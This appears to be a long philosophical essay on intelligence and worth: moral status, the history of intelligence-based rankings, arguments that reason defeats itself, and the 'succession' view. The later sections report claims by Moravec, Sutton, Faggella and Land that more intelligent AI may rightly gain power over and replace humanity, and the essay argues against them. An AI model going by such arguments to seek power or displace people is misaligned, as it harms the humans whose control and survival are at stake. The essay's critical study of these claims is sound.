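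A weak point in Aristotle's account is the claim that only good people can see what is best. Some villains seem to know perfectly well what is good and not want it. If they do, it is even harder to hope that intelligence will supply the right aims, because a person could see correctly what is best and still not aim at it.

### Worth that does not depend on intelligence

Another objection concerns the people who have or lack intelligence. Langton (2007) starts from Korsgaard's distinctions and asks whether a woman called Maria has value "in herself". Even if she does, her worth might depend on her intelligence, which is part of her. To rule that out, we have to say that her worth would be the same if she were less intelligent.

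Most people believe something like this. Firefighters should try just as hard to save a woman with advanced dementia from a burning house as they would to save anyone else, even though she has lost much of her intelligence.

Pope Leo XIV (2026) connects the belief to AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical, or formal statement of Catholic teaching, about protecting the human person in an age of artificial intelligence. Leo opens with humanity, "created by God in all its grandeur", facing a choice, with a new Tower of Babel as one of the options. His account of the foundations of the Church's social teaching begins with the human person as an image of the Triune God, then turns to the equal dignity of all human beings and the supreme value of human rights.

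Leo calls AI "a valuable tool that requires vigilance". He sees two ideas behind its promises: transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond their biological limits, and posthumanism, which looks beyond the human being altogether. In his view, the authentic way to become "more than human" is through grace, the help that Christians believe God freely gives.

Some of these claims require belief in God, namely that God created humanity, that each person is an image of God, and that grace raises people above their nature. An atheist can accept the others: that all human beings have equal dignity, that they have rights, and that a useful tool may need watching.

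But the atheist then needs another reason for believing in equal dignity. Christians can appeal to the image of God, which they usually understand as something everyone has equally. Most of the secular candidates, such as reason or self-control, come in degrees. Some believers face a similar difficulty, because Augustine and Thomas Aquinas both located the image of God chiefly in the mind, and anyone who follows them has to explain why a better mind is not a better image.

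Most of the case for more intelligence stands despite this objection, because someone can think that intelligence improves people's lives without thinking that it makes them more important. A doctor who values health does not think that healthy people are worth more than sick ones. Amodei's hopes for medicine, for instance, do not depend on any view about whose life counts for more. The objection does rule out giving up some people's lives or rights because others, human or artificial, are more intelligent.

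### Are humans to machines as animals are to humans?

Equal human dignity is easier to defend when only human beings are involved. People also think that they count for more than animals, and when asked why, they often mention intelligence. This can get them into trouble:

1. Human interests take priority over the interests of other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. If greater intelligence gives one kind of being priority over another, it does so whichever kinds they are.
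3. Superintelligent machines would be more intelligent than humans and would have interests of their own.
4. So the interests of those machines would take priority over ours.

Many people who readily accept the first line will object to the last. They could deny that machines would have interests, since a machine that feels nothing may have no more at stake than a calculator, however clever it is. But this objection doesn't apply to any machine that could suffer or flourish.

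A more general answer is that moral status has a threshold. On this view, intelligence affects a being's status only up to a point. Every being past that point has full status, just as a person a mile inside the French border is as fully in France as a person in Paris. Machines could then be far more intelligent than we are without having higher moral status.

This blocks the second premise, but the threshold needs a justification. It would be convenient for us if it fell between chimpanzees and humans, with no further threshold higher up. Bostrom and Ord asked opponents of enhancement why the present level of intelligence should happen to be the best one, and we can likewise ask why the last threshold should happen to lie just below us. Newborns and people with severe cognitive disabilities may also fall below any threshold that excludes animals.

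Some people answer by appealing to the equality of persons, where a person is someone who can give reasons, ask for them, and hold others to account. Persons owe one another equal respect because they stand in this relation, whatever their differences in ability. This justifies the threshold better, because anyone who can demand an explanation from us seems to deserve one. There would also be no higher threshold to reach, since a machine that argued better than we do would still stand in the same relation to us.

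The problem with babies remains, however, and equality might not protect us much. Amodei imagines millions of copies of one system. If each copy were a person with an equal claim, human beings could become a small minority who have equal rights but are outvoted on everything.

The remaining answer is to reject the first premise and say that intelligence never justified our priority over animals. I think this is the most convincing answer, because we do not give more intelligent people priority over others. A physicist does not get two votes, or a place ahead of her less gifted brother in the queue for a kidney. If intelligence justified our priority over animals, it would be strange for it to make no difference to priority among humans.

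If we give up the premise, we may have no general priority over animals, and their suffering may count as much as similar human suffering. Most people would then have to change what they eat. Or our priority may rest on something else, such as a special duty to our own kind, like the duty parents have to their own children. That duty would let us put human beings first regardless of their intelligence, but it would also let machines put machines first, if they are a kind too.

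None of these answers would make us safe, because the argument is about what machines would be entitled to do, not what they would do. Even if every philosopher agreed that we had no right to eat cattle, that agreement would not protect the cattle.

### Ranking people by intelligence

People have used claims of superior intelligence to justify ruling over others. Cave traces this to Aristotle, who held in the *Politics* that reason marks some people out to rule from birth and that a person who lacks it is "a slave by nature". Aristotle also placed men above women, and humans above other animals. Cave says this view was far from dominant over the next two thousand years, when Europeans put more weight on piety and inherited right.

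In Cave's account, it came back in the seventeenth century for two political reasons. Republicans wanted to replace hereditary rulers with talented ones, and European empires wanted to justify conquest. If the people they conquered were mentally inferior, the empires could present taking their land as a duty.

Scientists looked for evidence by measuring skulls, until the facts proved them wrong in the mid-nineteenth century. Galton then tried to measure ability directly, and coined the word "eugenics" for the project of improving human stock by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging others.

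Alfred Binet designed the first test that resembled a modern IQ test in France in 1905 to find children who needed special education. In the United States, psychologists active in the eugenics movement used it to rank people. One of them, Lewis Terman, predicted in 1916 that future experiments would reveal "enormously significant" racial differences in intelligence. During the First World War the US Army tested 1.75 million people, and in 1923 Carl Brigham used the results to rank what he called the Nordic race highest in intelligence. He later admitted that his analysis of racial differences was baseless. By then his analysis had contributed to immigration laws that kept many Jews from eastern and central Europe out of the United States as the Nazis were gaining power.

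Like Klotz, Cave treats "intelligence" as a thick concept, but he thinks the judgement it carries is about who deserves power. He thinks this judgement persists, and cites an American study which found that women and African Americans are less well represented in academic fields whose members believe that success takes brilliance. The study found a correlation, so the belief may not be the cause.

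The history gives us good reason to be suspicious when people who rank others by intelligence end up at the top of the ranking. It does not show that intelligence is unreal, that tests measure nothing, or that the concept was uniquely harmful. Cave explicitly takes no side on the science, and he notes that talk of the "civilised" and the "savage" served the same purposes. He does not propose to give up the word "intelligence".

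Terman's and Brigham's rankings were false, but someone who objects to them only on that ground has not rejected the principle that the more intelligent are entitled to rule. That person would have no grounds to object to being ruled by a machine that really was more intelligent than everyone. Cave describes this as a dilemma for the elite, who must either hand over their position to the machines or give up the ideology that justified it.

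Cave also uses the history to explain why people fear superintelligence. He argues that men who have long heard that the clever are born to rule will expect clever machines to rule them, and he cites Kate Crawford's remark that the loudest voices on this danger belong to "affluent white men". He may be right about where some of the fear comes from. But people can fear a real danger for bad reasons, so we can't use his explanation to judge how worried to be.

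## The view that reason can turn against its own purpose

Kant and Aristotle thought that intelligence does harm when it serves bad aims, but neither claimed that becoming more intelligent makes people's aims worse. Several social theorists have made roughly that claim. In their accounts, people develop a powerful means to some end, and the more they use it, the less able they are to reach that end or even remember it. Most of these theorists write about reason rather than intelligence, and they chiefly mean *instrumental reason*, which finds efficient means without examining the ends. This is close to the ability to achieve goals.

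### Means that become ends

The sociologist Georg Simmel took money as his example in *The Philosophy of Money* (1900). Money is useful only because people can exchange it for other things, yet a miser prefers it to anything it could buy. Simmel thought this extreme case grew out of the sensible habit of focusing on the next step toward a goal. Someone who wants bread may first have to train as a bookkeeper, find a job and earn a wage, and a trainee who keeps thinking about bread will make mistakes in the accounts. But if there are enough steps, people can forget what the steps were for.

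Forgetting the original end is not always a loss. A man who takes up carpentry to feed his family may come to love it for its own sake, and then he has work he loves as well as a living. A miser is worse off because money does him little good unless he spends it. But he could stop being a miser tomorrow if someone persuaded him that hoarding was a mistake.

Max Weber explained in *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–5) why stopping can be harder than that. Calvinists believed God had already decided whom to save, and many looked for signs of their salvation in disciplined, successful work. Their religion also condemned luxury, so they reinvested what they earned. Later generations lost the faith but could not drop the habits, because by then employers who cared less about profit lost customers to those who cared more, and workers who would not keep up lost their jobs.

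Weber also quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who feared that religious revivals destroy themselves. Wesley argued that religion makes people hard-working and thrifty, which makes them rich, and that riches make them proud and worldly, which weakens their religion. He thought Methodists could prevent this by giving their money away, and only their own unwillingness could stop them. Weber's employer is in a worse position, because he may see what is wrong and still go bankrupt if he is the only one to act on it. Historians dispute how much Protestantism contributed to the rise of capitalism, but competition pressures employers wherever their habits came from.

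### Horkheimer and Adorno on enlightenment

The best-known argument that reason defeats itself comes from two German philosophers who had fled the Nazis. Horkheimer and Adorno (2002), in *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a book they finished in Los Angeles in 1944 (2002 is the date of the English translation), wanted to explain why humanity was sinking into "a new kind of barbarism". By "enlightenment" they mean the advance of thought in general, not only the eighteenth-century movement. Their opening essay, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, is dense and often asserts where it should argue, but it contains an argument along these lines:

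1. People developed rational thought to free themselves from fear by mastering nature.
2. To master things, they learned to treat them as measurable and interchangeable.
3. Mastering nature also takes self-discipline and organised labour, so people came to treat themselves and one another in the same way.
4. Reasoning of this kind finds means to any end and cannot tell anyone that an end is wrong.
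5. So the means by which people freed themselves from nature became means by which some people dominate others.

They say a shaman spoke to a particular wind or snake, whereas a scientist sees a laboratory rabbit as just a specimen. In an industrial society, people eventually see themselves as specimens too, as "statistical elements, successes or failures".

The extreme case is the Nazi death camp, where officials planned murder as they would a timetable. Malloy, in *Dialectic and Enlightenment*, compares this with Hegel's account of the Terror in the French Revolution. The Terror was chaotic and the camps were orderly, but in both, people were only means. The revolutionaries at least claimed to serve the common good, however vaguely they conceived it, whereas instrumental reason has no goal of its own and can be used for any purpose.

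Horkheimer and Adorno's main illustration is Homer's story of Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax, orders them to row, and has them tie him to the mast so that he can listen. Everyone survives, but the rowers never hear the song and know only that it is dangerous. Odysseus hears it but can't act on it, like someone in a concert audience. When he signals to the men to untie him, they leave him tied. Malloy finds the same pattern in other episodes, where Odysseus preserves himself by sacrificing part of what made his life worth preserving. He escapes the Cyclops by giving up his name, and he resists the sorceress Circe by giving up pleasure.

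The story illustrates that self-control requires sacrifice, but for Odysseus an uncomfortable hour at the mast is much better than death. The story would describe reason turning against its purpose only if such sacrifices together outweighed the life they save, and an ancient poem cannot show that they do. The rowers are a more troubling example because they do the work, miss the song and have no say in the arrangement.

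The weakest step in the argument is from treating things as interchangeable to treating people that way. A hospital cook who counts the patients to order enough meals is treating them as interchangeable for that purpose, but may still care about each of them. Horkheimer and Adorno therefore need to explain why treating people as interchangeable should drive out caring about them, and they give two reasons. One is that people who trust only what they can calculate become suspicious of every other kind of reason, including moral ones. The other, in their preface, is that rising productivity could make the world more just but also gives the groups that control the machinery a disproportionate advantage over everyone else. The second reason is a claim about power, which is much easier to check than a claim about the nature of thought.

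### Habermas's objection

Jürgen Habermas, who had studied under both men, accused them of "boundless skepticism toward reason". If all reasoning is a form of domination, so is the reasoning in their book, and nobody has a good reason to believe it. *Adorno's Failed Aesthetics of Myth* (1999) adds that Habermas thought they failed to appreciate what modern societies had achieved, and that he compared their critique with Nietzsche's attack on science and morals.

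Habermas also thought they had overlooked a kind of reasoning. In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), he distinguishes reasoning that aims at success from reasoning that aims at mutual understanding. Jurors discussing whether a witness lied try to convince one another with reasons, and any of them can be challenged to show that a claim is true. A juror who bribes the others aims only to get the verdict he wants, which defeats the purpose of a jury. Habermas did think that money and bureaucracy can push reasoning aimed at understanding out of places that need it, such as families and schools. But his worry is more limited than theirs, because he identifies where the damage occurs and leaves people a way to discuss it.

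The charge that Horkheimer and Adorno contradict themselves by using reason to criticize reason is not quite fair. People can use reason to find faults in reason, just as they can use a sentence to point out a grammatical mistake. Horkheimer and Adorno also say in their preface that they have no doubt that freedom in society is inseparable from enlightened thinking, and that they want to prepare a "positive concept" of enlightenment. But they planned to set it out in a second book that they never wrote, so readers do not learn which reasoning to trust.

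### Is reason to blame, or domination?

*Redeeming Reason*, a 1998 essay from the Institute for Social Ecology, argues that Habermas and his followers reverse the book's account of cause and effect. In the essay's reading, reason deteriorated because some people used it to dominate others; it did not cause the domination. The essay quotes Horkheimer's *Eclipse of Reason*, which traces the desire for ever more power over nature to the structure of society and not to human nature. *The Concept of Enlightenment* also supports this reading, since it blames "a social context which induces blindness".

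Other passages suggest the opposite. The preface describes a tendency toward self-destruction as "inherent in rationality from the first". The Institute for Social Ecology essay concedes that the book is "flatly self-contradictory on several crucial questions", so quotations from it will not settle the matter.

The social reading is more plausible as a claim about the world. A government can use a census to work out where to send vaccines or to find the members of a minority it wants to deport. The counting is the same in both cases, but how the results are used depends on who controls them and whether anyone else can stop those people.

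But then reason is a conditional good, and nothing has turned against itself yet. openDemocracy's *It only needs all* names the condition, which is that technological reason does good only when people tie it to the goal of a full life for everyone, free of exploitation and oppression. As with Kant's good will, there is a reversal only if advances in technology make that goal harder to reach, and the remark about productivity in the preface suggests how they might. If new machines always strengthen the people who own them, everyone else has less power to insist on a share. (Arguments about gradual disempowerment by AI have the same structure.)

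History since 1944 gives this claim mixed support. In many rich countries, ordinary people gained pensions, health care and longer holidays while productivity rose sharply. Horkheimer and Adorno had already argued that the masses become more powerless and pliable as they receive more goods. But if people are powerless whether they get more or less, it is hard to say what evidence could count against the theory.

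The Institute for Social Ecology essay argues that the domination of other people, of oneself and of nature must all end together or not at all. This makes the problem worse and by definition rules out gradual correction. On this view, a country that freed its slaves but kept damming its rivers would still not be free of domination.

In the German essay *Maschinendämmerung*, Hayner (2025) applies the book to large language models, AI systems that learn to write from huge quantities of text. Horkheimer and Adorno wrote that thought was becoming an automatic process that imitates the machine, so that the machine can finally replace it. Hayner thinks the new systems fulfil this almost uncannily, and argues that they can never go beyond what already exists because they learn from existing data. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a theorem in geometry can be new even though it follows from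 axioms that mathematicians already had.

Adorno made a better point in a 1964 radio talk that Hayner quotes. Computers already did some formal reasoning better than people, and Adorno thought that people who devoted themselves to such reasoning would become inferior copies of the machines. But he also described a humane use for computers, taking over enough of people's thinking to free them for thoughts that no procedure could produce. On this view, the effect of the machines depends on what people do with that freedom. In line with the social reading, Hayner himself interprets the fear that machines will take revenge on us as a fear that powerful tools will not benefit everyone in a society divided by class.

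### Illich's two thresholds

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, tried to identify when a useful institution starts to defeat its purpose. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he describes two thresholds, using medicine as an example. He says medicine crossed the first around 1913, when a patient with a standard disease first had a better than even chance of getting effective treatment from a trained doctor. After that, medicine did a great deal of good, but each addition achieved less. In his view, it reached the second threshold in the mid-1950s, beyond which more medicine meant more suffering, because treatments made people ill and left them less able to look after themselves.

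The evidence since then is against him on medicine, at least if we judge by length of life. Life expectancy in the United States rose from about 70 in 1955 to over 78 in 2023. Not all of the increase came from medicine, and some treatments do harm, but there is no sign that more medicine was making things worse overall.

Illich's most famous example is the car. In *Energy and Equity* (1974) he calculates that a typical American man spends 1,600 hours a year on his car and travels 7,500 miles in it. Dividing the miles by the hours gives 4.7 miles an hour. The hours include driving, sitting in traffic, parking, and working to pay for the car, petrol, insurance, tolls, taxes and fines. Illich leaves out the time people spend in garages, hospitals and traffic courts, and counting it would lower the speed further.

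A critic would first question the working hours. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 7,500 miles takes 300 hours, which leaves 1,300 hours for everything else. Even if the man spent an hour every day parking and sitting in extra traffic, 935 hours of work would remain, nearly half of a full-time year of 2,000 hours. Few people spend half their pay on a car. The table shows the result if he spends a fifth of his pay.

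| What is counted | Hours a year | Miles an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Illich's total | 1,600 | 4.7 |
| Driving at 25 mph, and a fifth of the working year | 700 | 10.7 |
| Driving at 25 mph only | 300 | 25.0 |

It would be a mistake to leave out entirely the work people do to pay for a car. But even by Illich's own total, driving is faster than walking, which is about 3 miles an hour. It is slower than cycling, which Illich greatly admired.

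Illich has a better argument, about distance. When most people have cars, shops and workplaces move further away, and people who used to walk to the shops have to drive. Illich called this a *radical monopoly*, because the car displaces other ways of getting around instead of merely competing with them. If cars have doubled the distance between a man and everything he needs, half of his 7,500 miles only make up for the change, and his effective speed falls from 10.7 miles an hour to about 5.4.

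Illich thought that vehicles start to do harm once they go faster than about 15 miles an hour, because some people then save time by making others lose it. He gives little evidence for the figure, and the calculation about the car doesn't support it, because an average speed of 4.7 miles an hour doesn't show whether one more car would save time or waste it. A radical monopoly isn't permanent, either. After protests in the 1970s over children killed in traffic, Dutch cities built cycle paths and took space back from cars.

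### Lewis on power over nature

Illich asked what a powerful tool does to the people who use it, while C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar and Christian writer, asked in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) who controls the tool. For example, people can travel by aeroplane and listen to the wireless, but others can use the same inventions to bomb them and feed them propaganda. Contraception gives the people alive now power over later generations, who have no say. Lewis concluded that what we call humanity's power over nature is a power that some people have over others, with nature as the instrument.

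He then imagined this power becoming complete, with a small group of planners able to shape human minds as they liked through selective breeding, education and propaganda. They could decide what all later generations would value. But they would have come to see values as things they manufacture, so in Lewis's view no value could guide their choices, and they would act on their strongest impulses. Since those impulses come from nature, humanity's final conquest of nature would end with natural impulses determining what everyone values.

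Lewis's claim about power is truer of some inventions than of others. A government can withhold a vaccine, but once a disease has been eradicated, nobody can control who benefits. His claim about the planners is weaker. Parents who choose to teach a child honesty do not stop believing in it themselves, and a psychologist who discovers why people recoil from cruelty usually still recoils from it. Lewis could reply that his planners have given up every inherited value, but then his conclusion applies only to people who have done that, which excludes most tyrants, since they have had convictions.

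The part about power still holds despite this objection. Rulers who shape people to like being ruled leave them in a bad position, even if the rulers mean well, because those people would no longer object if something went wrong.

### Hirschman's case against such arguments

The economist Albert Hirschman noticed that people had been predicting reversals for two centuries and that many of the predictions sounded alike. Hirschman (1988), in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture that became part of his book *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), sorted the standard objections to reform into three theses:

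- *Perversity*: the reform will produce the opposite of what it is for. Critics of the English Poor Laws said that helping the poor created more of them, and Charles Murray said much the same of American welfare in 1984.
- *Futility*: the reform will change only the surface and leave the deep structure of society as it was.
- *Jeopardy*: the reform will endanger some earlier achievement, as when opponents of wider voting rights said that democracy would destroy individual liberty.

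A reversal that looks like perversity, in which an effort defeats its own aim, is often closer to jeopardy, in which the effort achieves its aim but people lose something they already had. Midas got the gold he wanted but lost the ability to eat.

Many of the predicted disasters never happened. The historian Jacob Burckhardt wrote in 1845 that he expected rule by the masses to bring only tyranny. Britain had extended the vote to nearly all adults by 1928 and did not become a tyranny. Italy and Germany did fall to dictators, but Hirschman thinks it arguable that decades of writing against democracy helped bring this about.

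People can also see reversals that are not there. In 1936 Colombia passed a land reform meant to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, landowners responded by evicting their tenants, who ended up as landless labourers. Hirschman went through the historical record and concluded that the law had been useful in various ways and did not deserve its bad reputation.

Hirschman accepts that some policies backfire, but he thinks it happens less often than people claim. Some unintended effects are welcome. Some policies give people little reason to abuse them, since hardly anyone would blind themselves to qualify for a disability benefit. More often, a side effect cancels only part of the gain. For example, he thought seat belts might make some drivers careless but were unlikely to increase deaths overall. He had no data, but the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found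 that wearing seat belts reduced traffic deaths in the United States, and found no significant evidence that it made drivers more careless.

Hirschman's main reason for optimism is that governments usually make policy in small, repeated steps, so they can notice a bad effect and correct it. This is a good reason when mistakes are small and those who suffer from them can complain, but not when the first mistake is irreversible or the people who would notice it have lost the power to act. He also suspects that analysts enjoy explaining how everyone else has blundered, which may be true but doesn't make their conclusions wrong.

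Acting on a mistaken perversity argument does harm too. In 1834, Parliament accepted the argument that poor relief made people idle, and tried to confine relief to workhouses grim enough to deter people from applying. The results were so cruel that they discredited the argument for a long time.

*The rhetoric of reaction redux* (2022) points out that these theses come from both left and right, although Hirschman thought the right was fonder of them. Illich, Horkheimer and Adorno were not conservatives. Hirschman also found matching bad habits among reformers, which he described again in *The American Prospect*. Reformers warn that disaster will follow unless everyone adopts their plan at once, claim that history is on their side, and assume that all good things go together, so that no reform can conflict with another. He thought this last habit could be dangerous, because people who are sure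 that nothing stands in the way of a reform may feel justified in sweeping aside anything that does.

He advised reformers to look for ways their plans could backfire, but not to keep looking forever. He describes a memorandum about a plan to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages. It listed everything the fathers might do in response, from taking jobs off the books to moving to another state under a new name. All of these responses were possible, but the list showed very little about how many fathers would do these things.

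### What a reversal argument has to supply

These disputes suggest four requirements, which match the four steps of a reversal:

1. *A named condition.* The argument has to say what makes the thing worth having, precisely enough for people to tell whether they still have it. "A truly human society" is too vague, and "people can get to the shops without a car" is not.
2. *A mechanism.* Pursuing the thing must itself damage the condition, and on a large scale. A list of things that could go wrong, like the memorandum about absent fathers, is not enough.
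3. *A threshold.* Seat belts could make drivers careless and still save lives, so the argument has to say roughly when the losses overtake the gains.
4. *A reason why correction fails.* Something has to stop people from noticing the harm or from repairing it.

Weber's answer to the last requirement is competition, and it is a good one. The other writers offer different answers:

| | Condition | Mechanism | Threshold | Why correction fails |
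|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horkheimer and Adorno | People are free from fear and domination | Calculation spreads from things to people, and technology strengthens those who control it | None | People who can only calculate cannot see what is wrong |
| Illich | People can still do things for themselves | Radical monopoly | About 15 mph for vehicles, the mid-1950s for medicine | The alternatives disappear |
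| Lewis | Values that nobody in power has manufactured still bind the powerful | Power over nature becomes power over minds | Complete control over what people value | Later generations do not want to object |

Horkheimer and Adorno's account is the weakest. Because they trace the damage back to Homer, they identify no point at which reason began to do more harm than good, and they give us no way to tell whether it has. Their explanation of why nobody corrects the damage is interesting but too strong, since they and their readers noticed it. The social reading of their argument has a better mechanism, but it also identifies no point at which the harm outweighs the good.

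Lewis offers a more complete argument. If some people could decide what all later generations would value, we would have good reason to expect that nobody would correct their mistakes. But no one had that power in 1943, and we cannot infer from the effects of complete control how much harm partial control would do. Propaganda and schooling have often failed to make people want what their rulers wanted.

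Illich comes closest to meeting all four requirements, and he gave dates and speeds that other people can check. He was probably wrong about medicine, and his figure for the car looks inflated. His idea of a radical monopoly holds up better. Someone who lives ten miles from the nearest shop, with no bus and no safe road to cycle on, may know what cars have done to the town and still need a car to buy food.

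## The view that intelligence matters more than humanity

Illich and Lewis judged a tool by what it does to people. If machines left people powerless or extinct, both would have called that a failure, however well the machines did. Defenders of the succession view, by contrast, could accept more intelligent machines replacing us, and some look forward to it.

### Mind children

In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children, who would inherit our knowledge and culture instead of our genes. The comparison makes the view appealing because parents expect their children to outlive them and don't usually regard this as a defeat. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a critical essay in The New Atlantis, quotes Moravec's forecast that the human race will find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny".

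Moravec hoped some of us could join the machines. He thought a person is a pattern of activity, not the body that supports it: "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is jelly." On this view, a person could move into a machine and later merge with other minds, as their civilisation spread out from the sun and turned lifeless matter into thinking matter.

The New Atlantis doubts that much of the person would survive the move into a machine. The machine would think far faster, forget nothing, and have different senses and interests. It might recognise its human original only as an adult recognises himself in a baby photograph, because other people tell him who it is. Moravec also imagined such minds resurrecting the dead, but love and curiosity about one's ancestors are human motives, which the machines might not share. Bostrom likewise warns that people attribute human-like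 drives to intelligent systems without reason.

Comparing intelligent machines to our children is also misleading about how they would replace us. Most parents die of old age, not because their children push them out. But Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who share Moravec's hopes, expect a "better and more competitive organism" to crowd us out of our niche on Earth.

### Sutton's four steps

Richard Sutton won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on machines that learn by trial and error. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable, for four reasons:

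1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

The first step is weaker than Sutton needs it to be, since countries that disagreed about most things still agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, although the Soviet Union secretly broke the ban. The fourth step describes human politics poorly, since brilliant physicists often work for mediocre ministers, but it may hold when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between people and chimpanzees. The conclusion also covers more than replacement by machines, because Sutton expects power to pass either to AI or to people who have augmented themselves with it. Machines would hardly have replaced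 humanity if our descendants had brain implants but still married, voted and buried their grandparents.

Sutton also thinks we should be proud, because people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years and building one would be a great success. He then invites us to take the point of view of the universe, which has gone from dust to stars to planets to life. In his account, living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can improve it. (This is not yet true of AI, because developers have to study their trained models to find out what goes on inside.) He says it is "our choice" whether we regard the machines as our offspring or as strangers.

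Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and nobody would want to hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were family. Sutton said that humanity's record is poor and that most people have little influence over governments. Patel agreed that things can be bad enough to need changing, as they were in Russia under the tsar, but said he would have wanted to know what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

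### Will it happen, is it permissible, and is it good?

Sutton claims that succession will happen, that it would wrong nobody, and that it would make the world better. Each claim needs its own argument.

None of these follows from the others. Everyone will die, but that doesn't make death good or murder permissible. If a burglar gives stolen money to a hospital, the result may be good, but he still had no right to take it. The last speakers of a language may be entitled to let it die, even if its death is a loss.

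In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton writes that if AI is the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, we should embrace it with courage and pride. But inevitability would at most make resistance pointless, and would not give anyone a reason to be pleased.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. That may be right about machines that have interests, but a society can avoid enslaving such machines by deciding not to build them.

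Sutton is inconsistent about whether succession would be good. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he calls the arrival of superintelligent agents, which he expects to take several decades, an "unalloyed good" for the world. But he told Patel that there could also be bad outcomes. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) quotes a more careful answer about human extinction, which Sutton thinks would be OK if we really "were holding the universe back" from being the best it could be.

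Sutton also told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his first step, that nobody can decide for everyone. If that is true, nobody can refuse a successor on everyone's behalf, and people who don't want one will get one when somebody else builds it.

### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research firm, asks guests on his podcast, *The Trajectory*, what should come after humanity and how to define and create a "worthy successor". Samuel's *Inside the symposium where AI researchers debate creating humanity's 'worthy successor'* describes this successor as an AI so advanced that humanity would willingly cede control to it. Faggella's two main requirements are that it be conscious and that it be able to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience, so a machine that felt nothing and turned the planet into paper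 clips would meet neither.

This position is better than welcoming whatever wins, because it includes a standard for good succession that most possible successors would not meet. But we would have to judge the machine before we handed over control, and we have no agreed test for consciousness. Humanity would also have to cede control willingly, and it has not done so if a group of researchers is willing but everyone else is not.

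### Land's argument against orthogonality

Sutton and Faggella say little about why intelligence should be the thing that matters. The British philosopher Nick Land tries to show that nothing else could be. In his blog post "Against Orthogonality", he attacks the orthogonality thesis, on which intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passages and disputes them. With some help from Land's other posts, the argument runs like this:

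1. Whatever an agent wants, it will do better if it survives, is efficient, acquires resources and thinks creatively.
2. Nature has never produced a final goal except by exaggerating something that began as a means.
3. There is nowhere outside nature to look for goals.
4. So the drives in the first step "exhaust the domain of real purposes", and other goals are accidents.
5. Intelligence serves all these drives and can also improve itself. The pursuit of intelligence is therefore the only end that is not arbitrary.

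Few people dispute the first step, that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, which Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. It is harder to get from there to the last step. Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between planning and working, and what it achieves is the hours of planning multiplied by the hours of work. It does best with five of each, which gives 25, and achieves nothing if it plans for all ten. This is true whatever its goal is, so every such agent has reason to do some planning but not to spend all its time on it. In the same way, intelligence could be useful for every goal without any goal giving us a reason to pursue it without limit. Its usefulness also depends on there being goals for it to serve.

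Land replies that an agent that never stops improving its intelligence will beat one that stops to look after a garden. But the gardener can see this too, so it can improve itself just as fast while rivals threaten it and go back to the garden afterwards. Even if the gardener lost, that would show only that the winner was stronger, not that we should prefer it.

The second step works against Land. Parents probably love their children because ancestors who did so left more descendants. The love may have begun as a means, but parents now want their children to be happy for the children's own sake. If nature can turn means into ends, it can produce many real ends, and love is one of them. Intelligence also evolved because it helped animals survive and breed, so Land needs a reason to call intelligence a real purpose and love an accident.

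Land dismisses human concerns as "monkey business", and Pollack replies that he is "with the monkeys". He argues that Land's choice of goal is arbitrary. If there is something beyond nature, such as God, it may supply purposes that Land has ruled out without argument. If there isn't, no goal has any special authority, and Pollack is free to choose the happiness of human societies or love of his neighbour.

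In another post, "Will-to-Think", Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. Land thinks Gandhi should take it, because we should trust nothing above intelligence, and anyone who argues otherwise is already relying on thought. But people can rely on thought without putting it above everything else. For example, a woman who sees a child fall into a canal thinks just long enough to decide to jump in. Gandhi could also ask for a weaker pill, or wait until somebody understood what the pill does.

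### Who would benefit?

Even if intelligence were the right thing to pursue, intelligent machines might fill the galaxy with observatories without experiencing anything. If only beings with experiences can benefit from anything, those achievements would benefit no one.

According to The New Atlantis, Moravec's allies reply that we judge other people to be conscious from how they behave, so if machines behaved the same way, we would have the same evidence about them. But we also know that other people have brains like ours and came into being as we did. A language model trained on billions of human sentences would talk about feelings whether or not it had any. Whether such machines would be conscious is therefore still an open question, and it would be reckless to risk humanity's survival on the answer.

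### Taking the human side

Even if the machines were conscious and happier than we are, we might still be right to object. Bernard Williams explains why in his essay "The Human Prejudice" (2006). Critics of putting humans first call it a prejudice, like racism, and ask us to look at things impartially. Williams replies that things can matter only from somebody's point of view, and the universe doesn't have one. So when Sutton asks us to adopt the universe's point of view, he is asking us to adopt his own.

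Williams imagines benevolent and fair-minded aliens who learn all about us and conclude that the world would be better if they removed us. Some humans might find the aliens' reasoning persuasive. Williams thinks the right question to ask those humans is "Which side are you on?"

Loyalty is a poor excuse for taking what belongs to others, and nationalists who appeal to it usually go on to do something terrible to the other side. But people who decline to be replaced by more intelligent beings are not taking anything from anyone. They are no more bigoted than a man who won't donate both his kidneys to two people who would enjoy life more than he does.

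In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Samuel Scheffler asks how you would react if you knew that you would live a full life but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth 30 days after your death. He conjectures that many of your projects would come to seem pointless. Few people would want to begin a career in cancer research, for example. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on other people living after us, most of whom we will never meet.

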